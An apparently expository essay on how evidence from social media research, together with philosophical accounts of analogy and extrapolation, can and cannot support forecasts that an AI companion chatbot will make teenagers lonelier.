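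The World Happiness Report's *Executive summary* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) reports that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe. In the rest of the world, where social media is equally prevalent, their happiness has not fallen relative to that of adults. The Happier Lives Institute's commentary on the report, *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), notes that heavier social media use in the United States explains only a small part of its difference from Britain. The World Happiness Report also finds that, for girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school goes with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. These findings are also correlations, and they are compatible with real harm to some teenagers, but they make it unlikely that social media alone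 explains the decline.

*From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that persistent shortcomings in method across the research on social media led to a "misunderstanding of social media harms", and that studies of AI and young people will have the same problems unless researchers fix them first. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, examines how official bodies use this research. It compares three high-profile reports on social media and adolescent mental health, which reached different conclusions and had less than 1% of their sources in common. An assessor who cites a single authoritative report on social media may therefore be relying on its particular selection of studies.

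Evaluations of actual policies have so far added limited evidence. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear et al., 2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools that either restricted phones or allowed them. Pupils' mental well-being did not differ between the two kinds of school. But pupils at the restrictive schools did not use their phones less over the whole day, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of using phones less overall.

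In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young woman. A verdict about one plaintiff can depend on what the companies knew, and it does not show how much their platforms affect anyone else. Haidt and Rausch themselves write that their evidence does not prove that any particular plaintiff is right.

The evidence shows that heavy users of social media are worse off, and it is at least arguable that heavy use is part of the reason for some of them, particularly girls. The average effect in the best trials is small. An assessor would overstate the evidence by writing either that research has proved social media to be a major cause of teenage depression or that there is only correlation.

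### What trials on individuals can miss

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trial which changes one person's feed can miss collective effects. This is a reply to some defenders of social media, who argue that large trials with small or null results rule out serious harm.

In one experiment, Facebook showed users a message that let them announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message led to about 60,000 additional votes from the users who received it and another 280,000 from their friends. A count of only the users who received it would have missed more than four-fifths of these votes.

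Friendship could work like this too. If one girl leaves Instagram while her classmates stay, she may miss the messages in which they arrange to meet, and feel lonelier. If the whole class left, they might arrange to meet in some other way and see more of each other. A trial that takes individual teenagers off Instagram could therefore find no benefit, or a harm, even if feeds had made the whole class lonelier. Haidt and Rausch make a similar point about the experiments they cite.

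Stopping the use of a product also does not always undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine a trial that asks long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Short trials can even get the direction of an effect wrong. People who quit smoking become irritable and gain weight in the first two weeks, so researchers running a two-week trial might conclude that smoking improves mood and helps control weight.

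*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) found this asymmetry on a real platform. The study randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on made users' opinions on some issues more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. One likely reason is that users followed new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards.

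Companies' influence over research is another reason for caution. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the statistical standards in studies that involved Meta. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance would produce one like it less than 10% of the time. In collaborations on possible political harms, the researchers used stricter corrections. One of these studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The result was significant before correction but not after, so the study reported no significant effect. Strict corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, but they should be applied to benefits as well as harms.

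These arguments show that a null trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, but not that the harm exists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that feedback between users can also dampen or reverse an effect. The limits of short trials apply equally to trials that support Haidt and Rausch's view, since relief in the first week off Instagram might fade by the tenth.

Since December 2025, Australian law has required the major social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law affects whole groups of friends together, so if compliance is high enough, comparing Australian children's friendships and mental health with those of children elsewhere should reveal effects that trials on individuals cannot.

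### The mechanisms that forecasts borrow

We can know roughly how much harm social media does without knowing which mechanisms cause it. Assessors of AI products borrow six of these mechanisms, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported mechanism comes from newspapers and television. People sometimes imitate suicides they learn about from the news. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined studies that compared suicide rates before and after such reports. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13%. Where the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. The match in method is close to a direct test of imitation, because grief over a celebrity might raise suicides in general but would not explain why people chose the same method. The reviewers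 found no clear effect for reports of suicide in general.

In 1987, newspapers in Vienna adopted guidelines and stopped dramatic coverage of suicides on the underground. Suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, 1998, *Preventing suicide by influencing mass-media reporting*). The numbers were small and there was no comparison group, but the result agrees with the other studies and comes from a different method, an intervention. Parkkinen and colleagues look for this kind of agreement.

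Social comparison is the mechanism by which people feel worse about themselves after seeing others who seem more attractive or successful. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison Targets on Self-Evaluations and Emotions* (McComb, Vanman and Tobin, 2023) combined 48 studies in which researchers showed participants idealised posts and then asked how they felt. On average, the posts lowered participants' moods and opinions of themselves by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

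The effect is real, but these studies measure it within minutes. There is much less evidence on whether repeated exposure leads to depression or the effect wears off within hours. In a 2020 experiment that Meta called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less social comparison, depression, anxiety and loneliness. This fits the mechanism, but all four could have fallen for another reason, such as better sleep.

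The official's forecast depends on displacement, the claim that time on a feed replaces time with friends. The best test of this claim is a trial with adults. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family, but also more watching television alone. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

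So the step holds for some of the hour. The official's forecast assumes that at least three of seven hours a week would otherwise be spent with friends. This trial does not support a share that large for teenagers, who see their friends at school whether or not they use a feed. It also does not show that people felt better because of the extra company rather than the absence of Facebook.

Claims about unpredictable rewards have some of the thinnest evidence. The idea is that likes keep people checking their phones because, as with a slot machine, they never know when the next reward will come. The World Happiness Report quotes a senior data scientist at Meta who made this comparison in an internal discussion and worried that some users were addicted. The scientist had taught a university course on addiction, so the opinion deserves some weight, but it is based on general psychology rather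 than a measurement of how unpredictability affects the product's users.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) comes closer. It analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that users posted sooner when their posts had been earning likes at a higher rate. An experiment with 176 participants gave a similar result. These findings support the claim that social rewards shape behaviour. But the study examined how many likes people got, not how unpredictably they arrived, and it did not measure harm, so we can't use it to decide between Torney's predictable dopamine hit and the varied replies that JCOTS describes.

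Assessors who worry that chatbots will narrow people's political views usually cite the "filter bubble", in which a personalised feed shows users only what they already agree with and so makes them more extreme. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues tested whether seeing like-minded content has this effect. During the 2020 American election, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. Eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, did not measurably change.

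This is a direct test of the step, and it counts against the mechanism, at least for adults over three months. The preceding argument about whole networks also applies here, because the users had years of Facebook behind them and their friends' feeds stayed as they were. Other trials suggest that feeds influence politics by different routes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,250 users of X saw either more or less content expressing hostility to political opponents. Over ten days this moved their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. If hostile posts matter more than like-minded ones, an assessor should worry more about whether a chatbot is hostile to anyone than about whether it agrees with the user.

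Finally, people form one-sided attachments, called parasocial relationships, to television presenters, characters and online creators. Companion chatbots seem an obvious successor. The evidence on the older attachments is mostly about the comfort they give, though forecasters often assume that they made people lonelier. In experiments reported in *Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009), thinking about a favourite television programme protected people's mood and self-esteem after a reminder of trouble in a close relationship. *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (Lotun et al., 2024) found that people rated these attachments as better than acquaintances at meeting their emotional needs, though worse than close friends.

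These studies did not test whether people who get comfort from a screen look for less of it elsewhere, though that is possible. None of them measured whether the attachment led anyone to lose friends. An assessor who uses this mechanism to forecast loneliness is therefore adding the harmful step without evidence.

For the companion chatbot, the official should therefore treat displacement as a disputed finding and lower the forecast's probability accordingly. The official should also drop any appeal to slot machines or to lonely television viewers unless new evidence turns up. Using the three simpler grades, the six mechanisms compare as follows:

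| Mechanism | Evidence on the step itself | What remains untested or contested | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reported suicides | Deaths by the reported method rise by 30% after celebrity cases; suicides on Vienna's underground fell when coverage changed | Effect of ordinary reports | Well supported |
| Social comparison | Idealised posts lower mood and self-evaluation by about 0.24 standard deviations | Whether brief effects add up to depression | Well supported for brief effects, disputed for lasting harm |
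| Displacement of time with friends | Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day, part of which went to friends and family | How much time teenagers lose, and whether this makes them lonelier | Disputed |
| Narrowing of views by personalised feeds | A one-third cut in like-minded content changed no measured attitude | Effects over years and across whole networks | Disputed |
| Rewards on an unpredictable schedule | More likes lead to quicker posting | Whether unpredictability matters, and whether it harms users | Weak |
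| One-sided attachment to media figures | Attachments give comfort | Whether they replace friendships | Weak |

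## Check that the new product works the same way

Even if a mechanism harms people in the older medium, the official still has to find out whether it operates in the chatbot. Assessors usually argue by analogy that it does, because the two products are alike.

Medicine has long allowed such arguments. In a 1965 lecture on how to tell causes from associations, Austin Bradford Hill listed analogy among nine things to consider. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had recently caused severe birth defects, and doctors knew that rubella in pregnancy could harm an unborn child. Given these cases, Hill said, we would accept "slighter but similar evidence" about another drug or another viral disease in pregnancy. But as Wilde and Parkkinen (2017) note in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, he considered none of his nine points necessary or sufficient to establish causation.

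Hill's remark could be advice that doctors should act on a weaker suspicion because birth defects are so terrible. It could also be a claim that such a suspicion is now more likely to be true, because thalidomide showed that a drug that seems safe for the mother can maim her child. A regulator may care about both readings, but only the second helps a forecaster estimate the probability of harm.

### When an analogy carries evidence

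Counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy holds. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He therefore thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they were inhabited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses Reid's argument to show that a list of similarities may prove little.

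A similarity can even make an analogy's conclusion less likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today, but it was more likely to support life because cold hinders life. Similarly, if a feed and a chatbot both let parents set a time limit, that shared feature makes them more alike but makes harm less likely.

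The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good scientific analogy must meet three requirements:

- The two things share observable properties.
- In the familiar case, the shared properties are causally connected to the further property that someone wants to infer.
- Nobody has shown that the new case lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the familiar one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these requirements as an advance but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the electricity he produced in his laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. He predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal connection between this property and the other twelve. Hesse also did not define "essential", and the same difference may matter for one inference but not for another. For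 example, a chatbot's lack of photographs matters a great deal to a forecast about body image but hardly at all to one about lost sleep.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy starts from the particular conclusion being drawn. In the familiar case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature being inferred. Bartha calls this connection the prior association, and it determines which features are critical. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, which requires that no critical feature is known to be missing there.

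Prinstein compares likes on social media to a chatbot's praise. Both offer approval, which keeps teenagers coming back to social media and might do the same with chatbots. The analogy holds if any approval has this effect, but fails if likes work because classmates can see them, since a private chat has no audience. The research on likes measured approval from other people, so we can't tell from it which is true. The comparison is worth testing, but it gives little reason to be confident of the result.

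Many good analogies only give us a reason to run a test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds chemically similar to morphine, looking for one that relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and then humans showed that it did. The curved tails justified those tests, but not prescribing the drug.

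### The analogy in numbers

Poellinger (2020), in *Analogy-Based Inference Patterns in Pharmacological Research*, develops a Bayesian framework for arguments by analogy, in which confidence in a hypothesis is a probability that is revised as evidence comes in. He distinguishes three sources of support for a claim about what a drug does: relevant studies, established causal knowledge, and computational models. An established finding about one drug can support a hypothesis about another if the two are similar in a way that is relevant to the effect.

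A much simpler calculation than Poellinger's is enough to explain Hill's remark. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of drugs of some kind harm unborn children, and a pharmacologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a new drug affects them exactly as an older, related drug does. If the older drug turns out to be harmful, the probability that the new one is harmful rises from 5% to 33.5%, which is the 30% chance that it acts the same way plus 5% of the remaining 70%.

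Suppose the pharmacologist then receives case reports that are four times as likely if the new drug is harmful as if it is harmless. These reports would raise the probability of harm from 5% to 17% without the analogy, and from 33.5% to 67% with it. Because the analogy gives a higher starting probability, the pharmacologist can reach the same conclusion with weaker evidence.

If there were no chance that the two drugs act alike, rather than a 30% chance, the discovery about the older one would not change the prediction for the newer one, however many features they shared. An assessor who compares a chatbot with a feed also needs to estimate the chance that the two work the same way, which is hard to do without studying the chatbot.

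### The extrapolator's circle

Before relying on research about feeds, the official should know that the chatbot affects teenagers in a similar way. But an official who already knew how the chatbot affects teenagers would not need that research. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which is mainly about how we can learn about humans from experiments on animals.

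Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book and explains why Steel rejects the easiest solution, which Steel calls simple induction. Simple induction assumes that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. The less anyone knows about the new case, the fewer such reasons they will have, so ignorance would make extrapolation easier to justify. A forecaster makes this mistake by assuming that a new chatbot works like a feed because nobody has yet found a relevant difference.

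*Models and mechanisms* argues that any account of extrapolation from animals must explain how the inference can be justified even when the animal and the human differ in ways that affect the result. The account must also explain how anyone can know that the animal is suitable with only limited information about humans. Steel answers both challenges with comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal step by step, then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where the two are likely to differ enough to change the result.

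### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on crops such as maize and peanuts. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to it get cancer more often, but this correlation could have another explanation, and testing aflatoxin on people would be unethical. Researchers therefore need another way to find out whether humans respond to it more like rats or more like mice.

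Rats metabolize aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes convert it into a reactive compound, and in phase II, other enzymes make that compound harmless. Any of the compound that remains can bind to DNA at the base guanine, forming DNA adducts. Cells with these adducts mutate unusually often, and characteristically an adenine-thymine pair replaces a guanine-cytosine pair. Researchers found the same mutations in activated cancer genes in exposed rats, but not in unexposed rats.

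Metabolism was an obvious stage to compare because species often process a chemical differently, and this often determines whether it causes cancer. Phase I was similar in all three species, though faster in mice. Phase II was extremely effective in mice but not in rats or humans, so someone who compared only phase I might have wrongly expected mice to be in at least as much danger as rats. The characteristic mutations also appeared in both living rats and human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that the rat is a better guide to humans than the mouse.

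The method saves work because an early difference in a mechanism matters only if it changes a later stage. If aflatoxin can cause tumours only by damaging DNA, researchers who compare the DNA damage indirectly check every step before it. Steel calls a stage like this a bottleneck.

Steel also reports that human cells had considerably more adducts than rat cells, so the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in humans. Trott reasonably cautions that part of the difference might come from studying the human cells in a dish and the rat cells in living animals.

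### Does the human evidence make the rats redundant?

Howick and colleagues argue that Steel has not escaped the circle. His evidence that phase I is similar in rodents and humans comes from a study that included humans, and his evidence that phase II is similar in rats and humans comes from a study of human material. They object that researchers who have the human data no longer need the rats. Bottlenecks don't help either, because researchers would have to know where the human bottlenecks are and be sure that the poison can't bypass them.

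Howick and colleagues also complain that the phase II study tested human blood samples in a laboratory and did not measure clinical outcomes. The criticism is fair, but it undermines their charge of redundancy. The human data showed how human cells process aflatoxin. They could not show that an animal that processes it this way gets cancer from eating it. The rat study showed that, so the conclusion needed both studies.

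The objection still has some force, because nobody observed the last stages of the process in people. Steel's argument works only if damaged DNA leads to tumours in humans much as it does in rats, and if human cells behave in the body as they do in a dish. The second assumption does not always hold. In laboratory tests, the herbal remedy St John's wort stimulates enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. But a clinical study suggested that it did not lower the levels of certain steroids in people, presumably because something in the body compensated.

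When we know only part of a new case, an older study can therefore still help if we don't yet know the outcome and the older study covers the part we're missing. The part we do know must also be one that could have surprised us, as phase II did in mice.

Cancer experts reason this way when they lack adequate studies of cancer in humans. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical found in tobacco smoke, coal tar and some foods, as carcinogenic to humans although such studies had not established even a correlation. According to Wilde and Parkkinen, the classification rested on animal experiments together with evidence from human and experimental studies about how the chemical acts. Benzo[a]pyrene had caused tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks, so the effect is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one species.

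The classification is a committee's judgement, so it can't prove that the reasoning is reliable. But it is a clear case in which animal studies were still needed despite human data about a mechanism. It also suggests that an assessor of AI products should look for mechanisms that recur across older media. If studies had found that television, video games and feeds all displaced friends, that would be a stronger reason to expect the same of a chatbot than a finding about feeds alone.

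Wilde and Parkkinen also point out that a precise claim requires closer similarity than a rough one. The agency decides whether a chemical can cause cancer, without estimating how much cancer it causes. The official forecasts a 3-point rise in loneliness, which is a precise claim, so the chatbot would have to resemble a feed very closely for research on feeds to support the forecast. The claim that the chatbot makes some teenagers lonelier would require much less similarity.

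Other philosophers would give the older study more or less weight. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, whose position Poellinger mentions, hold that experiments on animals can only generate hypotheses about humans, because species have evolved causally important differences. That seems too strict for benzo[a]pyrene, though it may be about right for a single study of a single species. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, wrote in 2010 that Steel's method, comparative process tracing, was the best account of extrapolation so far, and that it was close in spirit to older accounts based on analogy but more detailed. On his view, the official doesn't have to choose between Bartha's conditions and Steel's method, because the method is a way to find out whether the conditions hold.

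Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that forecasts face a bigger difficulty because the later stages of a policy's mechanism do not exist in the target population until the policy begins, so nobody can compare them with anything beforehand. He therefore thinks comparative process tracing is unlikely to help with typical predictions about policy. He calls this kind of inference predictive extrapolation, and distinguishes it from attributive extrapolation, which concerns the effects of something people are already exposed to, such as aflatoxin. Researchers could study how human bodies handled aflatoxin because it was already in people's food.

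An assessor who judges a chatbot before its launch faces this problem in full. The official is in a better position because teenagers already use the chatbot. The official can observe how long they talk to it and what they have given up to do so, even though nobody has measured its effect on their loneliness.

Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms sometimes helps, often by giving a reason not to extrapolate. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on patients aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers. Comparing this one stage in younger and older patients would have been enough to see the danger, without a complete account of how elderly bodies handle the drug.

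### Feeds and chatbots compared

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the kind of comparison that a forecast about chatbots needs. They describe a loop that feeds and conversational AI have in common. The service observes what a person does, infers something about them and adapts what it presents, and the person's response starts the loop again. Li and colleagues divide the loop into five parts:

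| Part of the loop | Social media feed | Conversational AI |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What people click, follow, react to and linger over | What people ask for, correct and confide, and whether they come back |
| Inference | Guesses at a person's interests | Interpretation of a person's aims, beliefs and situation |
| Personalisation | Choosing and ordering posts that already exist | Writing explanations, questions and advice for that person |
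| Influence | Exposure to posts, reactions from others and the visible norms of a network | Reassurance, recommendations and replies to what the person says |
| Updating | New ranking signals and the person's next choice | New context or memories and the person's next request |

Li and colleagues suggest that the loop may be tighter in conversational AI, for four reasons. A chatbot can write a new reply instead of choosing among existing posts. It can use what people say about themselves, such as why a suggestion was unwelcome. With memory switched on, it can carry information between sessions, and a general-purpose assistant can also carry it between areas of a person's life. They call this a hypothesis about what the designs make possible and point out that the same features can lead to better advice.

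Li and colleagues write that their comparison with social media identifies mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful. It also isn't evidence that any harms would be the same size as on social media. In the philosophers' terms, they claim that their hypotheses are plausible enough to test, without saying how probable the hypotheses are.

The two technologies differ most in influence. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage on social media later expressed more of it, and adapted to the norms of their networks. A teenager in a private chat with a chatbot has no network with norms to adapt to. The chatbot may encourage her outrage by agreeing with it, but that is a different cause, which the researchers did not test.

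The comparison is also more useful for some steps of the official's forecast than for others. All five parts of the loop concern how a service adapts to a person and how the person responds. They help explain why a teenager might talk to the chatbot for an hour a day, but not what happens to her friendships afterwards.

### The official's forecast, stage by stage

When feeds and chatbots both raise concerns about "engagement", an official can overlook that the chatbot lacks part of a mechanism that causes harm on feeds, such as social comparison. On a feed, a girl sees a flattering photograph of a classmate, compares herself with her, and feels worse. A private chat doesn't show her classmates' photographs, so the mechanism lacks its first stage and the official doesn't need to compare the later ones. The well-supported finding that idealised posts lower people's mood therefore isn't evidence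 about this chatbot. That would change if the company added public profiles, or if many users asked the chatbot to rate their looks against other people's.

Displacement depends only on how much time a product takes up, so it doesn't matter here whether a teenager spends an hour scrolling or chatting. The evidence from feeds is weaker for displacement than for social comparison, but the displacement evidence is far more relevant to a chatbot.

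The other mechanisms that forecasts borrow can be checked in the same way, by asking what each one needs:

| Mechanism | What it needs | Whether a private companion chat has it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reported suicides | An account of a suicide, especially one that names the method | Only if the chatbot gives such an account |
| Social comparison | People who seem more attractive or successful | Mostly not |
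| Displacement of time with friends | Hours of use | Yes |
| Narrowing of views by personalised feeds | A selection of content that suits the user's opinions | In another form, since the chatbot writes the agreement itself |
| Rewards on an unpredictable schedule | Rewards that vary in timing or quality | In part, since replies vary but one always comes |
| One-sided attachment to media figures | A figure who does not respond to the individual | No, since the chatbot answers |

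The chatbot may still be harmful if the answer in the last column is "no". Teenagers may become more attached to a figure that answers them than to a television presenter. Research on presenters can't establish that, because presenters don't answer their viewers. Mechanisms that exist only in the new product need a separate search.

The first of the forecast's five steps is that the chatbot's features lead teenagers to talk to it for at least an hour a day. The official could check this within a day using the company's records, so there is no reason to rely on research about feeds, which differ from chatbots here in most of the ways that Li and colleagues describe.

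The second step is that at least three of the seven hours a week replace time with friends. The most likely difference between the two products is when people use them. If teenagers scroll through feeds on the bus but talk to the chatbot in bed, the chatbot will take more time from sleep and perhaps less from friends. The official could ask some users, and some of the teenagers on the waiting list, to keep a diary for two weeks, which would be much quicker than waiting six months to measure loneliness.

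The third step, that less time together weakens friendships, depends more on the friends than on the product, so there is little reason to expect it to work differently for feeds and chatbots. Older research could therefore help most with this step. But the official has little such research, because the trial in which adults left Facebook measured how they spent their time, not what happened to their friendships.

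The fourth step is whether the chatbot makes up for what the teenager got from friends. That depends on how much its replies are worth to the teenager, which only evidence about chatbots can settle. The fifth step, that the remaining loss raises loneliness by 3 points, needs the same evidence because the size of that loss depends on how much the chatbot makes up for.

The official has weaker evidence than the cancer researchers had. They lacked observations of the last stages in humans, but they could use observations from rats. The official also lacks observations of the last stages, and research on feeds covers only some of them, with disputed results.

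Time with friends is still worth measuring, because any harm from displacement has to come through a loss of that time. Suppose, for illustration, that the diaries show users spending one hour a week less with friends than teenagers on the waiting list do. The second step requires a difference of three hours, so the forecast as written has failed, even if the company's records show heavy use, though a weaker forecast might still be correct.

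If the diaries instead showed a loss of four hours, the forecast's probability would rise, but by less than it would have fallen with the other result. With each of the five steps 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole forecast began at 33%. Confirming the first two steps leaves three uncertain and raises the probability to 0.8³, or about 51%. Checking single steps is therefore better at ruling out a forecast than at establishing it, since the forecast fails if any one of its five steps does.

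Howick and colleagues' warning about routes around a bottleneck applies here too. Li and colleagues describe a study in which three weeks of repeated conversations with a sycophantic chatbot affected how satisfied people were with their real-world social interactions. If the new chatbot has the same effect, a girl could see her friends as often as before but enjoy it less. Her diary would show no change, but she might still become lonelier. The official should ask users how many hours they spend with friends and how they feel about that time.

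### Ranking past incidents by relevance

Checking a product this way takes time, and an assessor first has to choose which older cases to compare it with. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that automates this choice. A user enters an AI product, real or hypothetical, and receives a ranked list of past incidents that may be relevant to its risks.

The system draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where developers announce new ones. The language model GPT-4o described each incident and each product by choosing one value for each of eight features. For example, an application domain might be healthcare or finance. The system then scores a pair of product *P* and incident *I* as follows:

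$$\hat{y}(P,I) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{8} \beta_i\, m_i(P,I) + \beta_{\text{text}}\, \text{sim}(P,I) + b\right)$$

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for feature *i*, and 0 otherwise. The weight βᵢ determines how much a match counts. The next term increases the total when the two descriptions have similar wording. The constant *b* is also added, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

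Of the eight weights, the largest is for a match in the type of technology (1.178), and the smallest is for a match in how people interact with the product (0.489). If a pair would otherwise score 0.50, a technology match alone would raise it to 0.76, and an interaction match alone would raise it to 0.62. Tang and colleagues produced these weights by having GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs on six scales, such as contextual relevance and factual accuracy, and training the system to reproduce the average rating.

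The evaluation compared the system's top five incidents for each of 50 products with the top five from a simpler method that uses only the similarity of the descriptions. Removing identical recommendations left 246 comparisons. GPT-4o, which was not told which method had produced each incident, judged the system's choice more relevant in 212 of them (86.2%).

One of these comparisons concerned a digital wallet called Fryda. The system recommended an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations and account information. The simpler method recommended a controversy about the images Adobe had used to train its image generator. The leak is the more useful case for a company that stores people's receipts, although it happened to a very different kind of product.

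The 86.2% is a rate of agreement about relevance with GPT-4o, a language model. GPT-4o both supplied the ratings that the system learned to imitate and judged the result, so the system had an advantage over a method not trained on those ratings. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the judgements. One of them made the same comparisons, another verified them, and they agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of cases. This makes it more likely that the recommendations are sensible, but the checkers had designed the system, and they also judged relevance.

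None of this shows that the harms in the recommended incidents later occurred in the products. In a further test on 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026, which were new to the system, GPT-4o preferred the system's recommendation 85.3% of the time. Tang and colleagues did not check how these products later affected their users either.

The formula is also a refined way of counting similarities. Each match has a fixed weight, whatever harm the assessor is considering. For the companion chatbot, a match in the type of technology would count as much for an incident about leaked conversations as for one about a lonely user, although it might be critical to one harm and irrelevant to the other. On Bartha's account, the weights would depend on the conclusion being drawn.

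Tang and colleagues recognise that an incident's usefulness depends on explaining why its failure could arise in the new product, and that a technically similar case may have limited applicability. After a study with 21 participants familiar with AI, they added 13 features, including the failure mechanism, existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The expanded system beat the simpler method in 91.4% of comparisons, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because GPT-4o judged by revised criteria. A match in the failure mechanism received a weight of 0.356, less than half that of a match in the deployment setting, such as whether the product is a web or mobile app.

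The official could reasonably use such a list to find cases they would not otherwise think of, and then compare the mechanisms by hand. A better way to test the rankings would be to take products launched by October 2024, record which incidents the system ranks highest for each, and check whether similar incidents happened with those products in the following years. Even this test would miss many incidents, because few people report what goes wrong with a product that has only a few hundred users.

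## Look for mechanisms that cancel, reverse or add to the harm

Suppose the diaries show that teenagers who use the chatbot spend four fewer hours a week with friends than those on the waiting list. The users may still be no lonelier. The chatbot's effects other than taking up time may make up for the lost company or do harm of their own.

### One mechanism can hide another

**Masking** occurs when one mechanism hides or cancels the effect of another. Exercise burns calories, for example, but it also makes people hungrier, and those who eat more as a result may lose no weight or even gain some.

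Wilde (2021), in *Mechanistic reasoning and the problem of masking*, distinguishes two kinds of causal claim. A claim about a component effect concerns a single route, such as weight lost by burning calories. A claim about a net effect concerns the overall change from all routes combined. Doctors and patients usually care about the net effect, but knowledge of one mechanism only supports a claim about a component effect.

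The net effect can also depend on the setting. In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) compare soldiers who exercise and have their meals regulated with people who exercise to relieve knee pain and eat what they like. The soldiers lose weight, but the others may not, because they can eat more.

The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts was meant to prevent choking, but it probably failed because another mechanism worked against it. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* points out that a baby lying face down on a pillow may be unable to breathe.

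St John's wort may be another case. It stimulates drug-metabolising enzymes in the laboratory but did not seem to lower steroid levels in patients. Howick and colleagues presume that another mechanism compensated, but they don't identify it. The clinical study measured only androgenic steroids, such as testosterone, so it doesn't rule out an effect on patients' other medicines.

People's responses can also mask an effect. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, severe malnutrition among the youngest children fell by at least a third after a programme combined health care and education with extra food for young children and mothers. A similar project in Bangladesh had little effect. Howick and colleagues report that families there often gave the food to other relatives instead of using it to supplement mothers' and children's diets. A teenager's family might respond to a chatbot in a way that offsets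 some of its harm. For example, a father who notices that his daughter talks to it every evening might start taking her to see her cousins.

Suppose that losing time with friends raises the users' loneliness by 4 points on the official's 100-point scale, while comfort from the chatbot lowers it by 3. Loneliness rises by only 1 point overall, so the forecast of a 3-point rise is wrong. Even a perfect study of displacement alone would not have revealed the mistake.

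Anyone who believes in a mechanism can also blame an unknown masking mechanism whenever the expected effect fails to appear. For example, screening for breast cancer should save lives, because doctors can treat tumours more effectively if they find them early. But Wilde cites reviews suggesting that screening does not reduce deaths from breast cancer overall in certain age groups. One hypothesis, which may be true, is that the injury from a biopsy increases the blood supply to the area and helps the cancer spread.

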